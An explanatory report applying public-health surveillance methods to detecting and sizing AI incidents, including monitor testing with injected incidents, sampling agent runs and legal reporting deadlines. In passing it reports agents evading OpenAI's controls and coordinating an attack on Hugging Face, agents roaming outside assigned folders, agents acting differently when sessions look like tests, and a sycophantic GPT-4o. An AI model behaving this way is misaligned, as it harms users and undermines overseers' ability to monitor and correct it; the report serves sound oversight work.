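Because real biological attacks are rare, Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues simulated them in *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak* (2006). They modelled 3,000 releases of anthrax, worked out when the victims would see a doctor, and added those visits to real records from the area around Norfolk, Virginia. They then used a cumulative sum to search the combined data, and compared this method with ordinary medical care, in which doctors discover the outbreak through the first positive blood test.

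| | One false alarm every 10 days | One false alarm every 40 days |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks detected | 94–100% | 82–98% |
| Average time to detection by the system | 3.1–3.6 days | 4.3–5.1 days |
| Average time to detection by doctors | 3.7–4.1 days | 3.7–4.1 days |
| Outbreaks the system detected first | 51–59% | 19–28% |
| Average time gained | About 1 day | About 8 hours |

The ranges cover three sizes of release. With frequent false alarms, the system beat the doctors slightly more often than not. When the researchers made false alarms rarer, it usually lost. With anthrax, a day's delay in treatment can kill thousands of people. But some health departments routinely waited a day for a second alarm before acting, which could cancel the whole gain. The outbreaks were also huge, with 15,000 to 49,000 people infected on average, so the system would presumably do worse with small ones.

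The Solomon Islands' epidemic surveillance system detected large simulated outbreaks more often than small ones. According to *Epidemic surveillance in a low resource setting*, it detected about 12% of those that caused a small rise in patients and 41% of those that caused a very large one. Its false-alert rate was about 11%.

Reviews have found mixed evidence that syndromic surveillance works. Hyllestad, Amato and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of syndromic surveillance for the early detection of waterborne outbreaks*, examined 18 studies and found no conclusive evidence that it detects these outbreaks early. Sensitivity was 50% or less in the studies of real outbreaks that reported it, and generally over 70% in simulations. Combining several data sources looked promising, but mainly in simulations. *Early Detection and Monitoring of Gastrointestinal Infections Using Syndromic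 Surveillance*, which covers 29 studies, concludes that the method can be effective, though about a quarter of the studies were inconclusive.

People remain the more reliable source for small and unusual events. CDC notes that health departments have typically recognised outbreaks from accumulated case reports or from doctors and laboratory staff who told them about a cluster. *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks* reports that emergency rooms in Westchester County, New York, telephoned in several unusual events during nine months of syndromic surveillance. An AI company should therefore expect its count alarms to catch broad changes, and rely on reports from staff and customers for much of the rest.

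### Google Flu Trends

A signal can work well for years and then stop measuring what it used to measure. In November 2008 Google began estimating flu levels in the United States from people's searches. Its engineers had compared the 50 million most common searches with CDC's weekly figures for doctor visits for flu-like illness, and kept the 45 that matched best. The estimates were available within about a day, while CDC's figures took one to two weeks.

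*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google's flu estimates with health data from 2003 to 2013. The estimates explained 91% of the week-to-week variation in CDC's national figures during the years Google had used to build the model, but 64% once the model was running on new data.

In spring 2009 a new flu virus caused the first pandemic in over 40 years. Google Flu Trends estimated only about 3% of the extra illness that CDC measured. The pandemic came outside the normal season and affected different age groups, so people may have searched Google differently. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, describe a new version that Google introduced in September 2009, built with data from the start of the pandemic.

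The new version instead overestimated illness, putting the amount of extra illness in the winter of 2012–13 at 2.7 times what CDC measured. It also put the start of the season eight weeks too early and the peak three weeks too late. Google had also been changing its search engine, for example by suggesting further searches, and such changes alter what people search for even if nobody is ill.

The usual test of such a model would not have exposed either failure. In both periods, the estimates still explained about 90% of the weekly variation because they rose and fell at roughly the right times. But they were wrong about the size, which matters most to a hospital deciding how many beds to prepare. A company could make the same mistake if it checks only whether its monitor's flags rise when incidents rise.

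### What is different about AI

Google's search engine changed gradually, but an AI company replaces its model outright, sometimes every few weeks. Suppose a new model halves the normal number of flags from ten an hour to five, perhaps because it writes shorter explanations. If the team keeps the cumulative sum settings from the earlier example, an incident that doubles the count to ten won't set off the alarm, because ten was normal for the old model. If the new model instead raises the normal count to 15, the alarm goes off within hours although nothing is wrong.

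Starting a new baseline after each release solves this but creates a worse problem. If the release itself causes the incident, the new baseline includes the fault from the first hour. The flattering version of GPT-4o would have looked stable on such a chart. A safer method is to run the old and new models side by side on similar tasks during a staged release and compare their flags in the same hour. Reviewers then need to read a sample from both models to tell whether a difference comes from the agents' behaviour or only from their style.

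Growth in use shifts the baseline too. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents depends on how often AI systems cause harm, how much people use them, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. A company can remove most of the effect of growing use by dividing its flags by the number of sessions. This is much harder with public data because companies rarely publish usage figures for particular systems.

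There are also few past incidents to learn from. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to identify phases of rising and falling risk in reports about self-driving cars, a relatively well-documented field. The AI Incident Database contained 75 such incidents over more than ten years. The average reporting delay was 170 days, and 57% of the months had no incidents. The researchers judged their statistical models inadequate without a panel of experts to interpret the results.

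The numbers are even smaller for attacks by agents. Anthropic found four in its 481 million transcripts. A detector with a true sensitivity of only 47% would still flag all four 5% of the time. Trying many detectors makes such lucky results more likely, as it probably did when Google tested 50 million searches against a few winters of flu. If a team tries 50,000 possible warning signs, each of which appears at random in 10% of transcripts, about five will appear in all four attacks by chance.

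Language models now do much of the triage, so false alarms take up less staff time. Buckeridge and colleagues observed that a higher false-alarm rate may be acceptable if staff can rule out false alarms with little effort. A model can read 10,000 flagged sessions in the time a person needs for a few. If it dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the true ones, the company from the start of this section is left with about 100 false alarms and 85 true ones. A small team could handle that number, so the company could use a more sensitive detector.

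This works only if the triage model does not repeat the detector's mistakes. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) acknowledges that using one opaque model to judge another is circular. Models acting as judges also tend to favour their own output, long answers and the views of the person asking. The paper proposes explicit scoring rules and reference documents as partial remedies. In a small trial, the judge gave the same scores when it ran twice, but its reliability at scale is untested. Repeatable scores offer limited reassurance, because a judge can make the same error both times. For example, the monitor that accepted Claude Mythos 5's belief that its surroundings were simulated might well have accepted it again on a second run.

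A company can limit the danger by having people read a random sample of the alarms the model dismissed. If they read 300 a day and find no real case, probably fewer than 1% of the dismissed alarms are harmful sessions. With 10,000 dismissals, that could still mean up to 100 missed cases, so the team would need to combine many days of results before relying on the model.

### Testing the alarm with injected incidents

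When real incidents are too rare to measure a detector's performance, a company can create artificial ones. The anthrax study did this by adding simulated patients to real records, while Noufaily and colleagues simulated both the outbreaks and the ordinary records. An AI company can insert transcripts of past incidents, or of new ones staged by its own testers, into the data its monitors read. The company then records when each test incident begins, whether a monitor flags it, when a person opens the alert and when someone with authority decides what to do. From these records it can calculate the monitor's sensitivity and find where delays arise.

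Suppose a company injects 40 incidents over two months and its monitor flags 30. The estimated sensitivity is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 86%. Four real attacks would give a far less precise estimate, while 400 injections would narrow the interval to about 71–79%. Automated tests on that scale take little effort, so the company can repeat them after every model release. Tests that involve the on-call staff take more effort and have to be less frequent.

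Measures of delay also need to account for missed incidents. If a monitor flags the 30 easy cases within ten minutes and misses the other ten, its average delay over the flagged cases will look excellent. Noufaily and colleagues avoided this by giving every missed outbreak the worst possible score for speed. A company could instead report the share of all injected incidents it had recognised within ten minutes, an hour and a day.

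The injections should vary in size, speed and timing. Some should be a single session and others hundreds of sessions that are each barely suspicious, since a system may detect one kind well and the other badly. Some should start on a Saturday night, because Hugging Face lost time over a weekend in July. The staff on call should not know the schedule.

Tests with injected incidents can't measure what share of ordinary alarms is real. In the tests by Noufaily and colleagues, every method had a positive predictive value above 97%, even those that raised false alarms on one day in six. The researchers had put an outbreak into every series, so there was nearly always something to find. A company has to measure false alarms on its normal traffic by having people investigate a random sample of alerts.

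Artificial incidents also tend to be easier to detect than real ones, as the gap between simulated and real waterborne outbreaks suggests. Designers test for the failures they can imagine, and few would have imagined a hospital clerk typing "school incident" instead of a symptom. Some of the injections should therefore be designed by testers who did not build the monitor. Replaying recorded sessions has another advantage over staging new ones with a live agent, which may behave differently if a session looks like a test.

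Drills can lead responders to assume that every strange alert is a test. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff let a real problem continue after tracing it to a hacking exercise. Responders should treat each alert as real until they have decided what to do, and only then learn whether it was a drill. One person outside the response team should keep the list of test injections, so the company can end a drill before anyone shuts down a service that customers need.

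## Estimating the size of an incident while it is under way

Once responders know that an alarm is real, they have to find out whether the incident involves ten agent runs or ten thousand. Reading every transcript could take days, and many victims won't have reported anything yet. If responders have access to the runs, they can get a usable estimate within hours from a random sample. If they have only reports, they can adjust the count for late or missing ones, but the adjustments depend on assumptions that tend to fail during an incident.

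### Thirty clusters of seven

CASPER, the household survey that US health departments use after disasters, needs only 210 interviews. In CDC's two-stage design, organisers first divide the area into clusters, usually census blocks, and draw 30 at random, so that a block with twice as many households has twice the chance of being chosen. Interviewers then choose seven households in each cluster. In a block of 70 households, for example, they start at a random point and visit every tenth household, going up one side of the street and down the other.

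The two stages give every household the same chance of being interviewed. Suppose the area has 10,000 households. A block of 400 is drawn 1.2 times on average in 30 draws, and interviewers visit seven of its households each time, so each household has a 2.1% chance. A block of 50 is drawn 0.15 times on average, but interviewers visit seven of only 50 households, so the chance is again 2.1%. The share of the 210 households without clean water is therefore a fair estimate for the whole area.

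According to CDC's *Prepare for CASPER*, about 15 teams can finish the interviews in two afternoons, and the first results can be ready within another 36 hours. In an emergency, preparation can take as little as several hours. The results describe the whole area only if the teams complete at least 168 of the 210 interviews (80%).

For AI agents, the clusters could be customers' deployments and the households could be agent runs. Suppose a company serves 4,000 deployments that together produce two million runs a day, and it wants to know how many runs have picked up a harmful instruction. It randomly selects 30 deployments, with each deployment's chance of selection proportional to its number of runs, and takes seven runs from each, spaced evenly through the log. Reading the 210 transcripts at 20 minutes each takes 70 hours, so nine people can finish in a long working day.

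CDC warns against three sampling shortcuts that would all be tempting in an AI incident. Convenience sampling would mean reading the logs that are easiest to open. Target sampling would mean going to the customers with the worst damage, which makes the incident look larger than it is. Sequential sampling, or visiting one house after another, would mean reading seven consecutive runs, which may all belong to the same job. CDC lets interviewers replace a household after three failed visits, but they may never replace a cluster. If a chosen customer refuses access, the company should likewise report the gap instead of choosing a more cooperative customer, because the refusal may be related to the incident.

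A developer that holds all the logs doesn't need cluster sampling. In field surveys, clusters save interviewers from driving to 210 different streets, but a computer can draw 210 runs from the full list as easily as from 30 deployments. Cluster sampling makes sense when including each additional customer requires another request for permission.

### How much 210 runs are worth

Runs from the same deployment tend to resemble each other, so seven of them provide less information than seven runs from different places. Statisticians measure the loss by the design effect:

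design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of runs from each cluster and *ρ* is their similarity, from 0 if runs from one cluster are no more alike than any others to 1 if they are identical. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. With seven runs per deployment and a similarity of 0.1, the design effect is 1.6, and 210 runs are worth about 131. With a similarity of 0.8 it is 5.8, and they are worth about 36.

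Similarity within a cluster depends on what the survey measures. According to a survey manual from Nutrition International, the design effect may be small for wasting in children but large for the distribution of vitamin A capsules, which makes sense because a distribution team generally visits a whole village or none of it. A faulty update is like capsule distribution because it reaches every run in a deployment at once, while an occasional lapse in judgement is more like wasting.

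*Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) provides a little evidence on how similar agents are. The study followed 106 agents, built on nine models, through 20 data-analysis tasks each. The agents gave a wrong answer or none in 30% of tasks. When two agents with the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 42% (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), so the similarity was about 0.55 (1 − 0.19/0.42). With that similarity, 210 runs in clusters of seven give about as much information as 49 independent runs. Real deployments usually mix tasks, which should lower the similarity.

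In a second group of 200 agents, Jiang and Colditz found that agents looked around outside their assigned folder in 18% of tasks, but only 36% of the agents ever did so. If the behaviour had been spread evenly, about 97% of the agents would have done it at least once in their 18 tasks. Reading many runs by one agent would therefore be a poor way to estimate how common this behaviour is.

Even if the sample contains no bad runs, the true rate could be above zero. If a share *p* of all runs is bad, the chance of finding none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* clean runs one can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*.

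| Similarity within deployments | Design effect | Independent runs that 210 are worth | Upper limit on the rate if none is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 210 | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 0.55 | 4.3 | 49 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 5.8 | 36 | 8% |
| 1 | 7 | 30 | 10% |

Even the best case in the table, a limit of 1.4%, allows almost 29,000 bad runs a day at a company with two million daily runs. To show that fewer than one run in 10,000 is bad, the company would have to review 30,000 independent runs and find no bad ones. The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every bad run they read. If they recognise only 60%, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 5/*n*.

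Sampling more deployments improves the estimate more than reading more runs from each one. If the company reads two runs from each of 105 deployments, it still reads 210 transcripts, but at a similarity of 0.8 they give as much information as 117 independent runs instead of 36.

A small random sample can show whether something is common. After the attack on Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues took 30 agent runs at random and found that nine of the agents had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. The best estimate is therefore 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 49%, which would be between 180 and 590 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. The sample shows that the coordinator directed many agents, but not whether it directed a sixth of them or half. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either way would take more than 300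 runs.

The design effect doesn't apply to this sample, even though the agents were near-copies of each other, because the investigators drew single runs and not clusters. Their similarity would matter if someone used the 30% to predict the next incident, because all 30 runs would then count as one cluster.

### Three million images from Grok

The best-known attempt to measure an AI incident by sampling concerns Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering photographs, and many used it to make people appear undressed or in sexual poses. X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on 14 January.

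The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced in the first 11 days. It used an AI classifier to decide which were sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were classified as sexualised, which scales up to about three million. The centre also found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which scales up to more than 23,000. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* converts the totals to 190 sexualised images a minute and one of a child every 41 seconds.

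With a sample of 20,000 images, the 95% interval for the larger estimate is three million plus or minus about 30,000. The estimate for children rests on 101 images, so sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The classifier is a bigger source of error than the sample. The centre gave it an F1 score of 95%, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value but doesn't show which is weaker. If both are 95%, the images the classifier misses balance the ones it wrongly flags, and the total stays at three million. If it found every sexualised image but about one flag in ten was wrong, the true total would be about 2.7 million. If every flag was right but it missed about one sexualised image in ten, the total would be about 3.3 million. That range is ten times as wide as the range due to sampling. Even a tiny error rate would matter for the images of children,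 because wrongly flagging one harmless image in 400 would add about 50 false cases to the 101, but a hundred images are few enough to check by hand.

An independent estimate by The New York Times (2026) was much lower. The newspaper used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection manually. It estimated that 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million over nine days, were sexual images of women. Much of the gap arises because the centre also counted men and children and covered two more days. According to a report on Newswav, the centre's total included almost two million images of women, a little over 40% of everything Grok produced.

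A third group had reached a similar result much sooner. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January, covers more than 20,000 images. It found people in minimal attire in 53% of them, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, or about 43% of all images.

| Organisation | Dates of the images | Images examined | All people | Women only |
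|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Over 20,000 | 53% in minimal attire | About 43% |
| The New York Times | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Not counted | 41% sexualised |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | 65% sexualised | A little over 40% |

The figures agree so closely partly by luck, because they cover different dates and minimal attire is not the same as sexualised. But three groups using different methods all found that a very large share of Grok's output was of this kind, so the scale is hard to dispute. AI Forensics published its figure four days before X's first restriction, early enough that it could influence what the company did. The estimate of three million came out on 22 January, about two weeks after the period it covers.

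The rate also changed during the incident. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that by 13 and 14 January the share of people in minimal attire had fallen below 10%. Carrying the earlier rate forward would have added about a quarter of a million images a day to the estimate, most of which did not exist. The same update reports that Grok's own website and app still produced far more explicit images than X did, so the falling rate on X did not prove that the whole problem was shrinking.

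The most serious limitation is that the centre could not tell from the images whether the people in them had consented, or whether Grok had edited a real photograph or invented the picture. Its three million is therefore a count of sexualised images, not of victims. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, nevertheless has an AI-generated summary that describes all three million as non-consensual.

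Estimates like these also depend on the platform letting outsiders see its data. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research into such images by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems. Outsiders without a random sample have to rely on reports, which arrive late and never cover everyone.

### Correcting for reports that are still on their way

Nowcasting means estimating the present number of cases from late and incomplete reports. It requires a record of how long past reports took to arrive. If 80 reports of yesterday's cases have come in, and 40% of reports normally arrive by this point, yesterday's eventual total will be about 80/0.4 = 200.

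The correction matters most for the last few days, when most of the reports are missing. In this example, a company receives reports of fraud by voice clones:

| Day of the fraud | Reports so far | Share that normally arrives by now | Estimated eventual reports | Range due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four days ago | 95 | 95% | 100 | 95–105 |
| Three days ago | 102 | 85% | 120 | 110–130 |
| Two days ago | 98 | 65% | 151 | 130–170 |
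| Yesterday | 80 | 40% | 200 | 165–235 |
| Today | 24 | 10% | 240 | 150–330 |

The fraud has probably doubled since the start of the table, but a manager who looks only at the second column would conclude that it peaked three days ago and is fading. Almost any chart of recent incidents by date falls at the right-hand end for the same reason, and people regularly mistake the fall for good news.

Nowcasting fails when reporting delays change, and an incident often changes them. If a television programme prompts victims to report sooner, 60% of reports might arrive by the next day instead of 40%. The 80 reports would then mean about 133 cases, and the estimate of 200 would be 50% too high. If the reporting line is overloaded and only 20% of reports arrive by the next day, the same 80 reports mean 400 cases. Hurricane Maria slowed the registration of deaths in the same way. The second error is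 more dangerous because an overloaded line makes an incident look smaller just as it is getting out of control.

Reporting delays measured during the incident will look shorter than they are, because the slow reports have not arrived yet. Three days after an incident begins, every report received so far took three days or less, so a correction based on those delays will be too small. A better check is to compare cases of the same age. If 40% of reports normally arrive within a day and 65% within two, the number of reports for any given day should grow by about 60% between its first and second day. If it doubles instead, the old delays no longer apply. The company can also ask the people who run the reporting line whether they have a backlog.

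Even a perfect nowcast estimates only the eventual number of reports, not the number of victims. If one victim in a hundred reports, 200 reports mean 20,000 victims.

### Estimating cases that nobody reported

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. Biologists developed it to count animals by marking the ones they caught and seeing how many of those turned up in a second catch.

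Suppose the police have a list of 200 victims of a fraud and the banks have a list of 150, and 30 names are on both. The police list contains 30 of the banks' 150 victims, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all victims, there are 200/0.2 = 1,000 of them. The general formula is

estimated total = (first list × second list) / names on both

The two lists together contain 320 different people, so about 680 victims would be on neither. With only 30 shared names, chance alone gives the estimated total of 1,000 victims a range of roughly 750 to 1,300.

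This works only if being on one list doesn't make a person more or less likely to be on the other. If the police advise victims to call their bank, more names will be on both lists. With 60 shared names, the estimate drops to 500, although the number of victims is the same. If people who have already told their bank see no point in going to the police as well, the lists might share only 10 names, and the estimate rises to 3,000. Some victims, such as people who never notice the loss, are unlikely to be on any list, and the overlap between lists can't be used to count them.

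The formula can still work while an incident is growing. If the banks compile their list a few days after the police and draw evenly on old and new victims, it gives the number of victims on the later date. A change in how cases are reported is more harmful. If the police begin forwarding their cases to the banks on the third day, for example, the overlap between the lists jumps, the estimate falls, and the incident appears to shrink. Responders should therefore record when any such arrangement began and compare only the names that each organisation received independently. They can also add a third list, for example from a telephone company. If the three possible pairs of lists give very different totals, at least one pair is not independent.

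A company can apply the same formula to two monitors. If one flags 30 bad sessions and the other flags 40, with 20 in common, the estimated total is 60, of which the monitors together have found 50. But two monitors rarely err independently, so it is safer to treat 60 as a minimum.

Mistakes in matching can distort the estimate just as badly. In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of messages from the board to estimate how much of the attack their first 285 or so transcripts covered. Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned the attack, and the team found the senders of only three among its transcripts. OpenAI searched more carefully for the senders of the same 15 messages and found six. The capture-recapture formula gives about 1,400 agents in the attack with three matches and about 700 with six.

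OpenAI then repeated the exercise with around 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity, which would imply 950 agents. The investigators later counted about 700 in a much fuller set. The estimate was too high, probably because the agents in the first set wrote fewer messages than average or because not all of them took part. It would still have been useful as a quick estimate from a partial record. More importantly, the investigators learned from it that most of the evidence was missing.

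### Delays and phases in public incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents have both problems because they depend on news reports, which come late and cover only some events. Abraham and colleagues tried to correct for these problems, using the 75 self-driving incidents and 296 deepfake incidents (involving realistic fake images, audio or video of real people) from the AI Incident Database between March 2017 and September 2025.

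The average delay of 170 days for self-driving cars is misleading because a few very late reports pull it up. The curve fitted to the delays implies that over a third of the reports arrived within a week and half within about 17 days, while roughly one in eight took more than a year. A nowcast needs the whole curve, because the average doesn't show what share of reports has arrived after a week. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was much shorter, at one day.

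The researchers corrected the monthly counts for late reports, divided them by a measure of use, and adjusted the deepfake figures for media attention. The measure of use for cars was the number of miles that companies drove in California. For deepfakes, the researchers had to settle for the popularity of eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. They aimed to place each kind of incident in one of six phases, much as health agencies did with COVID-19 when case counts were unreliable.

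| Phase | What it means | Share of months for self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened | 57% |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and show no sustained growth | 0% |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls | 13% |
| Endemic and unmitigated | Incidents have settled at a high level | 10% |
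| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have made them fewer and less severe | 20% |
| Rare and mitigated | Controls work, and incidents are few and minor | 0% |

Each phase suggests a different response. Rare incidents may need only watching, while rapid expansion calls for immediate investigation.

The researchers could check the automatic classification of self-driving car incidents against a better record, because companies that test these cars in California must report every collision within ten days. The two records put a given month in the same phase only 15% of the time, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Allowing for a delay of up to six months did not improve the agreement much. Journalists don't choose collisions at random, and correcting for late reports can't fix a database that contains the wrong incidents.

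In October 2023, Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions fell almost to zero, but press coverage rose, so in the database the suspension looked like an increase in risk. An automatic alarm based on news reports would have gone off just after the danger had passed.

Abraham and colleagues therefore prefer a panel of experts who use the statistics as one input. As an illustration, they read the database reports themselves, setting aside Tesla's cars, which had human supervisors, and concentrating on California. They identified three turning points: the first incident with a Waymo car in February 2016, Cruise's expansion by June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. The two Cruise dates roughly match two of the most important changes in the collision record.

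This evidence is much weaker than the evidence against the automatic model. The researchers knew the industry's history, and they had the collision record they used to check their own reading. A proper test would give panel members only the database and compare their conclusions with a record they have never seen. Experts can also disagree, or follow the headlines as journalists do.

The deepfake results show that assigning a phase requires judgement. The statistics showed a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. The six-phase rules would have labelled the period since then "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers called it "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had reduced the underlying risk. That decision was reasonable, but the model did not produce it. In the self-driving data, a slightly different threshold would have moved 26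 months from one endemic phase to the other.

The phases are too slow for a fast incident because they use monthly counts and a three-month trend. A company could apply the same categories to hourly data from its own logs, which also give the number of sessions. It would still want a person to check whether a rise came from the agents, from heavier use or from a change in how people report.

### Publishing an estimate that will change

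People who repeat an estimate tend to drop its qualifications, as they did with the three million Grok images and with the household survey after Hurricane Maria. They can also give it more authority than it had. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post that described deepfake fraud as a default business model. Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, a Guardian headline attributed the finding to a "study". The essential qualifications should therefore be in the same sentence as the number, where they are hardest to leave out.

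A first notice for the fraud with the two lists might read: "As of 18:00 UTC on 3 March, we estimate that 1,000 people have lost money, and the true number is probably between 600 and 2,500. We have confirmed 320. We will publish a new estimate at 12:00 on 4 March." The range is wider than the 750 to 1,300 that chance alone would give, because the two lists may not be independent. It extends further above 1,000 than below it because victims who are unlikely to be on either list make the estimate too low. The confirmed number is a firm minimum, as long as someone has removed duplicates and false reports.

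A second paragraph should define a case and name the sources, the method and the assumption most likely to be wrong. AI Forensics (2026) did some of this in its flash report on Grok, stating that the report used data available as of 2 January, might contain manual errors and drew conclusions only about the images collected.

When an estimate could be wrong by a large factor, Mengesha and colleagues suggest dividing and multiplying it by an uncertainty factor to get a range. An estimate of 200 with a factor of two gives a range of 100 to 400. This suits incidents better than "200 plus or minus 200", which would include zero even if there were dozens of confirmed cases. The method provides no formula for the factor, so someone has to choose it.

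Comparing the uncertainty factors also helps identify which estimate to improve. Suppose a company expects 200 eventual reports, uncertain by a factor of 1.2, and believes that 1% of victims report, uncertain by a factor of three. It would estimate 20,000 victims. If the two errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor is about 3.05, giving a range of about 6,600 to 61,000. A perfect nowcast of reports would reduce the combined factor only to three. The company would learn far more by telephoning a random sample of customers and asking whether they had lost money and told anyone.

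Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, for example from 50 to more than 5,000, or if experts can't agree on a range. A company in that position can still publish the number of confirmed cases and explain what it is doing to find out more.

When a company publishes a figure about its users, the number of recorded cases can jump, which can be mistaken for a sharp rise in harm. One search of the AI Incident Database looked for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But a single entry can cover many cases, and the estimated number of cases rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of that increase must come from a few entries that summarise many cases, one of which is based on a statement by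 OpenAI about its users.

For the same reason, each new estimate should explain why it differs from the last. Suppose the estimated number of fraud victims rises from 1,000 to 1,600. The company might attribute 300 to new victims, 200 to earlier victims whose reports came late, and 100 to a wider definition that now includes people who lost cryptocurrency. Only the 300 new victims show that the fraud is still spreading. The company should also recalculate its earlier estimates under the new definition and keep the original versions online, so readers can see how much its first figures tend to change.

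## Reporting deadlines and acting before the evidence is complete

A company with a rough estimate of an incident's size has to decide whom to tell and whether to stop anything. Lawmakers have begun to set deadlines for telling the authorities, but they leave the second decision almost entirely to the company, which often has to make it on weak evidence.

### The legal clocks in December 2026

California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. A large developer that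 fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of an incident but allows only 72 hours to report one (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). According to the law firm Davis Polk, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and companies will report to the state's Department of Financial Services. In the version agreed in December 2025, the 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025).

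The European Union has separate rules for AI systems in sensitive uses and for general-purpose models. Article 73 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Sidhu and colleagues list its reporting deadlines, which range from two to 15 days depending on the harm. The July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so Article 73 probably applies to almost no one yet. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which most of the large developers have signed, sets specific deadlines in days.

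| Rule | Who reports to whom | What starts the clock | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers to California's Office of Emergency Services | Discovering the incident | 15 days | Yes |
| SB 53, imminent danger to life | Frontier developers to a suitable authority | Discovering the danger | 24 hours | Yes |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers to New York's Department of Financial Services | Determining that an incident occurred | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
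| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems to national authorities | Becoming aware of the incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Postponed in practice |
| EU code of practice | Signatories to the European Commission's AI Office | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Yes, but voluntary |

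These deadlines suit slow incidents. The next table shows how many times larger an incident becomes between discovery and the reporting deadline if nobody stops it.

| Deadline | Doubles every 6 hours | Doubles every day | Doubles every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 16 times | 2 times | 1.1 times |
| 72 hours | 4,096 times | 8 times | 1.3 times |
| 5 days | About a million times | 32 times | 1.6 times |
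| 15 days | No victims left to reach | 32,768 times | 4.4 times |

Even California's 15-day deadline leaves the authorities time to warn the public about a fraud method that doubles every week. But if an incident doubles in hours, no government will hear of it in time to help contain it unless the company reports well before the deadline. A late report can still protect other companies with the same weakness, and it gives regulators a record of what went wrong.

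The companies don't need 15 days to fill in the form, since someone could do it in an hour. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it arose from the company's own use of the model, and it lets companies amend the report later. IRMI, an insurance publisher, lists the same four items for New York. Neither list includes how many systems are affected or whether the number is growing, which an emergency office would most need to know. California could still add both. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) includes the triage of incident reports among the design choices the state faces in implementing the law, and notes that New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks.

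### Incidents that no clock covers

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did not trigger California's reporting deadline. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them apply only if someone has already been harmed. Even the theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts only if it leads to death or injury.

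The remaining kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The July agents got around OpenAI's controls, but lawyers could dispute for weeks whether they met the other conditions.

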